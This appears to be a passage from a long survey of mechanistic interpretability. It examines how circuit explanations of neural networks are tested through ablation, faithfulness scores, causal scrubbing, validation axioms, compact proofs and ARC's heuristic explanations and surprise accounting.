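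For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, the first circuit computes "a but not b" and "b but not a" as intermediate values, while the second computes OR and AND. The circuits always give the same output, but when both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are both 0 in the first circuit and both 1 in the second. Researchers can tell which circuit the network uses only by looking inside it or changing something there. If it contains both, they still need to determine how much each contributes to the answer.

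### Random networks and changing samples

An explanation can also look convincing when the network has learned nothing that works on new images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested methods that mark the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. It compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. The second group can memorise their training images but can only guess on new ones. One popular method marked different areas for the two groups, but the areas it marked for the second group still looked plausible.

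*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to newer methods. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analyses of the time, found apparent activity related to social emotions. The paper reports that several ways of explaining networks, including some that intervene on their activity, can give plausible results for networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against a definite alternative.

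In the group experiments, the networks that added modulo 53 made it possible to test whether the interventions could detect a false explanation. The coset explanation had to be false for these networks, but the interventions did not show this. Swaroop's method of rebuilding modular addition networks does pass this kind of test, since it does not work on random weights.

In language models, the circuit can also depend on the examples used to find it. Automated methods usually estimate how important each component or connection is on a sample of inputs, average the estimates, and keep whatever passes a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the circuit therefore depends on the whole procedure, not just the model. Changing the sample, the way the inputs are disturbed or the threshold can produce a different circuit, but researchers seldom report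 how much theirs would vary.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares EAP-IG, a method that scores the connections in a model, with a new method, CEAP, on four language models and three tasks. Earlier work had found that EAP-IG's circuits changed considerably when researchers drew a new sample of the same kind of sentences. The paper measures how similar two circuits are by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 would score 80/120, or 67%.

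CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and matched the models about equally well, so some of the variation must come from the method. But the paper also finds that sentences built on different templates activate different circuits. That variation comes from the model, and averaging over all the templates would hide it. A stable circuit can still be wrong, since a method can produce the same error on every sample.

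### When several explanations can all be right

Having several explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that explanations may coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. They also consider the practical view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network.

The first reply works when we can translate one explanation into the other, or when the two describe different levels. Rotation matrices and trigonometric identities describe the same steps in modular addition. The Clock and Pizza algorithms can also share an overall strategy. In the group networks, each neuron uses one representation and is also nearly constant on cosets, and these two descriptions together are more informative than either alone.

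The reply fails when two explanations give the same component different jobs at the same level of detail. For example, the ReLU layer either forms the matrix of ab or compares middle places without forming it. Wu and colleagues' formula supports the second explanation, since each neuron in it compares two numbers. The two XOR circuits also contradict each other if both are meant to describe the same neurons, because they require different values when both inputs are 1.

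On the practical view, the two XOR circuits are interchangeable for prediction but not for editing. Setting the first intermediate value to zero would make the first circuit wrong only when a is 1 and b is 0. The same edit to the second circuit would remove the larger number, making the output wrong whenever at least one input is 1.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter when several fit the same network. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not identify a single best explanation. They also question whether one should reject an entirely different explanation merely because it has one more component. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything it leaves out.

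## What do intervention tests show about the parts left out?

Researchers usually justify leaving a component out of a circuit by showing that the network works without it. They let the circuit run normally, ablate everything else, and compare the result with that of the intact network. How closely the two match depends on what the researchers substitute for the ablated activity.

### What replaces the missing activity

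Suppose a component outputs 7 on one sentence and 5 on average over many similar sentences. Zero ablation changes the 7 to 0, which removes both the average of 5 and the 2 specific to this sentence, so it tests whether the network needs the component at all. Mean ablation changes the 7 to 5, which tests only whether the network needs the component's output to vary from sentence to sentence.

Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another sentence, such as 4. This is always a value the component produces, whereas an average may not be. For example, a component that outputs either 1 or −1 may have an average of 0. But a resampled value also brings in information about the other sentence, which can push the network towards a wrong answer.

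*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the choice of ablation method can decide which circuit is correct. One example is a tiny transformer, with weights taken from a known program instead of training, that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x" at each position in a text. One of its connections carries useful information only about positions, which are the same in every text. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the network, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.

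An earlier study tested three automatic search methods on this network and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. The methods searched for the parts that matter under resampling, but the study compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit for resampling, all three methods had recovered it perfectly.

The same choice of ablation method arises for the indirect object task. Zero ablation requires a circuit to include the components that make GPT-2 small answer with a name at all, while mean ablation tests only what determines whether the model outputs "Mary" or "John".

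### The faithfulness score

The usual score compares F(C), the circuit's average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, with F(M), the whole model's:

faithfulness score = 100% × F(C) / F(M)

For the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, F(M) is 3.56 and F(C) is 3.10, so F(C) is 87% of F(M). On a sentence with exactly these logit differences, the whole model would assign "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", and the circuit would assign it about 22 times.

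The score measures how strongly the circuit favours the right name, compared with the model, and it has no upper limit. A circuit with an average difference of 4.45 would score 125%, because it would favour the right name more strongly than the model does. A circuit that favoured the wrong name on average would score below zero. The 87% is therefore not the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit explains, though people often read it that way, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

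### What the 87% left out

The circuit works in three steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two negative name movers work against them by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

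Wang and colleagues replaced only attention heads in their tests and left the MLP layers intact. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together made the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore depends partly on components that the explanation does not describe.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called the eight most important of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names or favoured "John". Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

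A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. The simpler circuit therefore scored better on faithfulness, even though it omitted known parts of the mechanism. It did worse on the completeness test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or all heads with the same role, the model did much better than the simpler circuit but about as well as the full one.

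The full circuit failed a harder version of the test. Wang and colleagues built up sets of heads to remove, each time adding the head that most increased the gap between the circuit and the model. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The sets mixed heads with different roles, and nobody has explained why removing them has this effect. The circuit therefore describes the intact model much better than the model with heads removed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to plan edits.

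The explanation did help predict an error. Since the model selects against repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed heads attending to the second "Mary", which their explanation does not cover.

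### Finding parts that can replace each other

Removing parts one at a time can miss redundant ones, like the two identical circuits in the imaginary network that motivated the completeness test. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the opposite intervention finds them. It runs the network on an altered sentence that gives a different answer, then restores the activity from the original sentence one part at a time.

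| How two parts work together | Corrupt one part in a normal run | Restore one part in an altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer stays | Answer returns |
| Both are necessary | Answer is lost | Answer stays lost |
| Their effects add up | Answer weakens | Answer partly returns |

Most search methods only corrupt parts of the network. Those that work step by step can find one of two redundant paths, because the second becomes necessary once the first is gone. The order of the search determines which one they find, and this may be one reason repeated searches return different circuits.

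Chen and colleagues combined both interventions and tested the resulting circuits on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing these circuits damaged the model more than removing same-sized circuits found by corruption alone, so the combined search had missed less. The circuits also varied less between searches. In the indirect object task, almost all the connections that could replace each other came from heads with the same role.

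But restoring a component only brings back what it did in the normal run. This method can find a redundant head that was already copying "Mary", but not a backup head that stays inactive until another head fails. To find such a backup, researchers have to remove the other head first, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far don't restrict what information the circuit's components may carry. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is stricter. The explanation has to state which features of the input matter at each point. The test then replaces the activity there with activity from another input that has the same features. If the explanation is right that nothing else matters, performance should hardly change.

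If an explanation is right that a head passes on only the position of the repeated name, then replacing the head's output with its output on any other sentence where the repeated name has the same position should not change the model's output, even if the names are different.

In modular addition, such a test could detect the dependence on a − b in a Pizza network. Suppose someone claims that the neurons of each frequency represent only a + b. For 30 + 20, the test could replace their activity with activity from other pairs that add up to 50, using a different pair for each frequency. But the strength of each frequency's signal also depends on the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. In the network with main frequencies 17, 3 and 44, every real pair has a factor above 0.4 for at least one of the three. The test can instead take a weak signal for each frequency from a different pair, which leaves the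 right answer with almost no margin over wrong ones. Taking all the activity from a single pair would not reveal the dependence on a − b, because the network adds that pair correctly too.

The full test also treats every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues left the full test out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes it impractical.

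### Checking every step alone and in combination

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that causal scrubbing compares outputs without directly checking that the network's intermediate values match the explanation's. They propose four requirements, which they call axioms.

The axioms need two translations at each step. One reads the network's activations as values that the explanation uses, such as "this clause contains x and not y". The other turns such values back into activations. For each step i, the four axioms then make these comparisons:

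| What the explanation computes | Does the intermediate value match? | Does the network's answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| All steps up to i | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |
| Only step i, from the network's own previous values | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |

An explanation satisfies an axiom with error ε if the comparison fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step alone is not enough. If ten steps each fail on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on up to half of them.

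Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x or not y", and up to five variables. The network seems to read the clauses first and then test different combinations of true and false values for the variables. In its last layer, 34 neurons become active for particular combinations, and one strongly active neuron is enough to produce the answer "yes".

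The researchers compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simple one, each neuron responds to any combination on a list. The other uses decision trees, which can also include combinations that make a neuron less active.

| Error when the explanation replaces the network up to this layer | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 34 neurons does not match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
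| The network's answer changes | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description is worse at predicting what the neurons do but better at preserving the network's answers. This is possible because a mistake about one neuron doesn't change the answer if another neuron already gives the right one. The less accurate description of the mechanism would therefore have scored higher on a test that compared only outputs.

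The low error rates for the answers also depend on how the researchers translated the explanation back into activations. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when translating back. Without this amplification, the answers changed on 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and on 24.9% with the decision trees.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition, whose components the 2023 paper had checked only separately. The explanation passed all four axioms with no mismatches on the test inputs. However, for the waves in a + b, Palumbo and colleagues counted two values as equal if they had the same effect on the final answer. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the network and the explanation disagreed on every input. The perfect result therefore shows that the remainder doesn't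 change the answers, even in combination, but not that the remainder is small.

### How the score changes with the test

Miller and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit again with small changes to the procedure:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower |
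| Replace activity at every word position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Replacing a whole head's output affects every later component that reads it, while replacing a connection affects only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. Replacing connections best matches their description, and that test produced the median well over 100%.

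The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Computing the percentages first gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%. If the model's own difference on a sentence is close to zero, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even for the middle half of the sentences, the percentages spanned up to 50 points.

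Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made of connections should be tested by replacing connections, as Miller and colleagues argue. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain, so a score means little without a description of the test.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

A score that varies with the test could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) examined this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, then measured its behaviour on separate prompts, usually as the share of its answers that agreed with the model's. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the behavioural measure.

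Some of the circuits came from exchanging parts of published ones, and others came from four automatic search methods. In four language tasks, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs from the search methods, depending on the method. Zero ablation did much worse on some tasks. In one, where the model has to give a year later than a given year, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs made from the published circuit, which is no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was right about 26 percentage points less often than the other.

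The rates for resampling are less worrying than they look, because half of the misranked pairs among the edited circuits for the four tasks differed in behaviour by no more than one percentage point. Each measurement used 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one percentage point can be three answers out of 300. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts could reverse the order of pairs this close. Still, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least five percentage points.

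The poor results for zero ablation have a different limitation. Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour under resampling, so circuits scored better if they worked better with resampled signals. The disagreement with zero ablation partly confirms Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that the two replacement methods test circuits on different tasks.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing these signals changes the conditions under which the circuit works. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried restoring up to 50 different selections of the model's original signals outside the circuits. At least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets for 96 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the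 groups of outside connections was enough.

The researchers chose the pairs and made many attempts, so the 96% does not measure how often context distortion causes misranking in general. Still, the result shows that a few signals from the remainder can determine which circuit looks better. Some components outside a circuit may supply conditions it needs without taking part in the steps the explanation describes.

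### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) describes how language models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. For instance, the examples might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and the model then has to label a new sentence. The paper's main model, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 attention heads.

According to their explanation, heads in the middle layers store the class of each example at its label. At the new sentence, reader heads attend to labels with a matching class and copy them. Another group of heads, the brakes, makes the model less likely to output the most recent label.

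Gao and Gao tested the circuit by keeping the heads they had identified and replacing the outputs of the others with outputs from another prompt. They replaced outputs only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The intact model had already processed the examples, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

The table shows the average margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong labels. Gao and Gao used two kinds of made-up labels: symbols such as "foo" and rarer ones such as "zorp".

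| Heads kept at the last position | Symbol labels | Rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 (49%) | 0.67 (59%) |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 (262%) | 2.40 (211%) |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that 79 heads account for about 60% of the margin, with the share ranging from 49% to 77% across both kinds of labels and both averages and resampling. They found the other 110 heads by using meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", as labels and removing heads one at a time. They call the circuit of all 189 heads complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

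The circuit clearly contains enough to produce the right answers. But Wang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires a small gap between the circuit's performance and the model's, whichever is better. For symbol labels, the gap is 0.89 with the 189 heads and 0.69 with no heads. For rare labels, the gaps are 1.26 and 0.95. By this standard, the 189-head circuit is less faithful to the model than an empty circuit, although it is much better at the task.

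A score above 100% means that the remainder reduces the margin on average. This could happen because the remainder contains useless leftovers, which may be why the modular addition network also did better without part of its remainder. Here, however, Gao and Gao found that removing the unidentified heads in the later layers raised the margin, and concluded that these heads mostly act as further brakes.

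Brakes lower the average margin, but they can be useful in ways it doesn't measure. Removing 24 identified brakes nearly tripled the margin, but the model then favoured whichever label had come last. With meaningful words as labels, removing the unidentified late heads strengthened the influence of the words' ordinary meanings by about 2 units of log-probability. These heads seem to help the model follow the examples when the examples conflict with those meanings. Wang and colleagues similarly suspected that the negative name movers make GPT-2 less confident so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

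A high score can also come from a mistake in the test. Gao and Gao at first took their replacement activity from the next prompt in their collection. For symbol labels, that prompt contained the same examples with a different pair of made-up labels, so the replaced heads still carried information about the right answer. The 79 heads scored 189% in this test, but only 49% when the activity came from a properly matched prompt.

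They had also tried replacing the missing activity with averages over ordinary text. The margin then fell below zero whether they kept the identified heads, a random set of heads or none, so they could not use this test to distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. If they had tested only the identified heads, they might have concluded that those heads did nothing.

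## Can an explanation be proved for every input?

Intervention tests run a network on a sample of inputs, with replacement values that the researchers choose, so they can miss an input or a combination of leftover signals on which the explanation fails. A proof could rule out such cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed turning an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a stated accuracy. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the stated accuracy comes to the network's actual accuracy.

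Such a proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Researchers use the explanation to decide which inputs the program can handle together and which parts of the network it can approximate. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed accuracy will usually be low.

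Either measure alone is easy to satisfy. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding, and proving that its accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses both measures together to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

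The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 31 and 30, the 31 gets more than three quarters of the attention they share. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output should hardly matter.

The researchers wrote 102 proof programs that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them:

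| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |

The second proof works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on every simpler sequence made from a sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

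A guarantee of 70% is only a lower bound on the networks' accuracy. The networks are the same throughout, but the shorter proofs cannot establish that more of their answers are right.

Gross and colleagues also counted the values each proof leaves open, which someone would have to fill in by observing the network. Running every sequence leaves 2³⁰ values open, one for each logit on each sequence. The second proof leaves 2¹⁴ open, and the shorter ones leave about 2¹³. Proofs that use more of the explanation are generally shorter.

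The guarantees also reflect how well the explanation fits each network. Some proofs describe the attention scores using a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number attended to. The better this direction captured a network's scores, the higher the guarantee tended to be, even for proofs of the same length.

### How small errors use up the margin

A proof has to assume that every term the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful value it could have, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It cannot replace those terms with an average or a value from another input, as an ordinary ablation does.

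Suppose an explanation predicts a margin of 3.5 between the right answer and the nearest wrong one. It leaves out ten terms, each of which raises or lowers the margin by 0.5. In the worst case, they lower it by 5, so the answer must count as wrong in the proof. But if the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the network fails only when at least nine of the ten terms are negative. This happens 11 times in 1,024, or about 1% of the time.

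To prove that the answer is right, the analyst has to find structure in these terms. If two of them always have opposite signs, they cancel, and the worst case falls from 5 to 4. A second such pair lowers it to 3. That is less than the margin, so the analyst now knows enough about the network to complete the proof.

Errors of this kind also arise when a proof treats two terms separately although both depend on the same input. Suppose one term lowers the margin by 2 only if the last number is 5, and another lowers it by 2 only if the last number is 60. A proof that takes the worst case of each would subtract 4, although no sequence can end in both numbers. Gross and colleagues reduced such errors by combining the part of one term that depends only on the shared input with the other term before taking the worst case. Without this step, the 70% proof would have guaranteed only 35%.

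The problem is worse when a network multiplies its components together. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. In that product, the direction for a number's size is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so that direction alone describes the product very accurately. But if a proof simplifies each matrix before multiplying, each becomes a simple part plus an error, and the product has 16 terms, 15 of which contain at least one error. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

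Multiplying the matrices out first avoids this but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretability would not always lead to shorter proofs.

### The bound for the modular addition layer

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer. Yip and colleagues attempted a similar proof for the ReLU layer in modular addition. They had explained this layer as performing numerical integration, with each neuron supplying a rectangle under a curve. They wanted to bound the error for all inputs using only the weights, in time proportional to the number of weights.

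Their method uses the fact that the curve, taken from the |x| part of ReLU, never has a slope steeper than 2. So at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve and the rectangle can differ in height by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences gives a limit that is the same for every a, b and c. A smaller term allows for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

The results for the four key frequencies, as fractions of the integral's average size, are as follows:

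| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 would be useless, because an estimate of zero for every integral would meet it. All four limits are below 1, so the explanation gives some information about every input, but the limits are more than ten times the actual errors. In the other networks where Yip and colleagues found small actual errors, the median limit was about 0.47.

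The limits are so high because they leave out how errors cancel. On a straight, rising stretch of the curve, a rectangle centred on its neuron's phase is too high on one side and too low on the other by the same amount, so the real error is zero. The proof instead adds the sizes of the two differences. The rectangles in a trained network are also not exactly centred on the phases. Centring them creates overlaps and gaps, and an overlap partly makes up for a gap next to it.

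Yip and colleagues say that they "don't know how to efficiently compute these effects", and conclude that they do not completely understand the numerical integration. The small error depends on the values of the 512 phases after training, which they describe only as roughly evenly spread. Their explanation therefore lacks more than a good mathematical estimate, even if they know what each neuron does.

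The result also does not prove that the network adds correctly, because it leaves out the main waves' contribution through the ½x part of ReLU, the path around the MLP layer and the constants added to the neurons' inputs. Proving a bound that includes every term is future work, according to Yip and colleagues.

### Proofs as a test of the group explanations

Wu and colleagues obtained guarantees of accuracy for a large fraction of the networks that multiply rearrangements. When they could not get a useful guarantee, they looked inside the networks and found that many did not fit the explanation. The failed proofs therefore helped to identify networks that work in some other way, which the intervention tests of the coset explanation had not done.

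A proof may fail because the explanation is wrong for that network, or because the explanation is right but leaves errors too large for the proof to handle. Further inspection is needed to determine which.

### Assuming independence instead of the worst

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC argues that a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, even interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. To keep the errors small, the proof would often have to show that no harmful pattern exists, and the absence of structure is very hard to prove.

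ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes that undescribed terms are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and gives a best estimate on that basis. For example, it would estimate that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, because nobody has noticed a pattern that favours any digit. In the example with ten error terms, it would estimate a failure rate of 1%, where the proof could guarantee nothing. But that estimate would rise to 50% if someone discovered that all ten terms always have the same sign.

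Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one neuron detects a curve and passes the signal to another, they assume that no undiscovered neuron cancels the signal. ARC also heuristically estimated the accuracy of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Its method roughly follows the 95% proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst, and comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

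### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation doesn't guarantee anything, so its quality needs another measure. ARC proposes counting how surprising the network's behaviour remains once one knows the explanation. In this scheme, an event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of one quarter carries 2. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

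The first part counts every fact about the network that the explanation needs, so an explanation can't succeed just by listing the results. The second part counts whatever the explanation treats as chance.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. A final gate joins the circuit's two halves, and the output is "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

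| What the explanation notices | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise at each of the 256 results from 1 bit to about 0.42. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit slightly more likely to disagree, but including it in the explanation adds almost as much surprise as it removes. It helps only in combination with the last observation, because together they show that the halves always give opposite answers, so one of the two inputs to the final OR must be true.

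Under this measure, a lookup table can count as an explanation only if no other explanation has a lower total. By the same count, a network that adds correctly modulo 113 starts with about 87,000 bits of surprise, since a random guess would get each of the 12,769 sums right one time in 113. A formula with a few frequencies and phases should greatly reduce this surprise, while a table of the answers would not.

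The totals depend on what the analyst assumes is possible beforehand. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit only if the analyst assumed that every gate was either an AND or an OR, with equal probability. No starting assumption is as obvious for a trained network, so two analysts could give the same explanation different totals.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

According to ARC, an analyst fully understands a network if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to produce the network. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, and reported its progress on three of them. These three process a list of numbers one at a time, update a few neurons after each number, and then output the position of the second-largest.

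| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

For the smallest network, ARC divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two logits is a fixed multiple of one number minus a fixed multiple of the other. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights and multiples took about 40 bits. The error came mainly from two regions where the multiples should have been equal but differed by about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

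This method is nearly brute force and would not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

In the 432-weight network, it could explain five of the 16 neurons. Several of them compute the largest number seen so far with one number left out. For example, after the network has read 3, 5 and 2, one neuron leaves out the 5 and holds the largest remaining number minus the latest one, or 3 − 2 = 1. This helps because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest.

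ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten of these leave-one-out values and gets 99% of the lists right. This shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons with those in its handmade one. ARC also had no way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grew as it moved on to more complex neurons.

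The one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 has over 500 times as many weights as the 16-neuron network, yet researchers have explained much more of it, so the number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Hundreds of neurons in the modular addition network do the same job with different phases, so one formula describes them all. The 16 neurons of the smaller network seem to have much less in common. ARC also sets a higher standard for explanations, and doubts that earlier work on modular addition has brought the field close to fully understanding the networks in ARC's collection.

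ARC now focuses on the easier goal of estimating a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider even this a major breakthrough for the 432-weight network.

### When is it safe to assume independence?

The best evidence for assuming independence comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (ARC researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks built from layers of neurons with random weights, without running any inputs through them. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them. It ignores more complicated relations between neurons.

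On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. They also estimated the probability of rare events well, often to within 30% even when an event was so rare that sampling would probably have missed it. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test.

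Even in random networks, the researchers had to choose carefully what to ignore. A neuron is perfectly correlated with itself but only weakly correlated with other neurons. When the method used the same rough approximation for both, its error no longer shrank as the networks grew wider. In networks with eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The guarantees do not extend to trained networks, because training selects weights for their combined effect. In modular addition, for example, the phases of the neurons' weak secondary waves follow those of the main waves. An analyst who treated the secondary waves as independent noise would have derived the wrong formula for the logits.

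*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* discusses the general problem using examples from number theory. Half of all whole numbers are even and a third are divisible by 3, and multiplying these fractions correctly gives a sixth for numbers that are both. The same calculation for divisibility by 4 and by 6 gives 1/24, but the true fraction is 1/12, because both properties require the number to be even. Among even numbers the two properties are independent, so the calculation works once it accounts for this shared requirement.

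In that example, the hidden connection is easy to find. But the post points out that cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key, and that some true statements have no proof, so no general method could find every relevant connection. The intern had thought that ARC was forcing together two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical guesswork. The post withdraws that criticism, because the reasons for a circuit's surprising behaviour can include both, but it keeps the objections based on cryptography and logic.

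Heuristic estimates are riskiest when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour in a network, because an estimate could be wrong with high confidence, whereas a worst-case proof would still be valid. To address this, ARC proposes building the explanation during training, so that it can use information about how the weights arose. Its researchers leave trained and deliberately manipulated networks as open problems.

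### Circuits with guarantees

Another way to make proofs feasible is to prove a narrower claim. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit's output stays close to the whole network's for every small change to the images in a given set, rather than guaranteeing the network's accuracy on all inputs.

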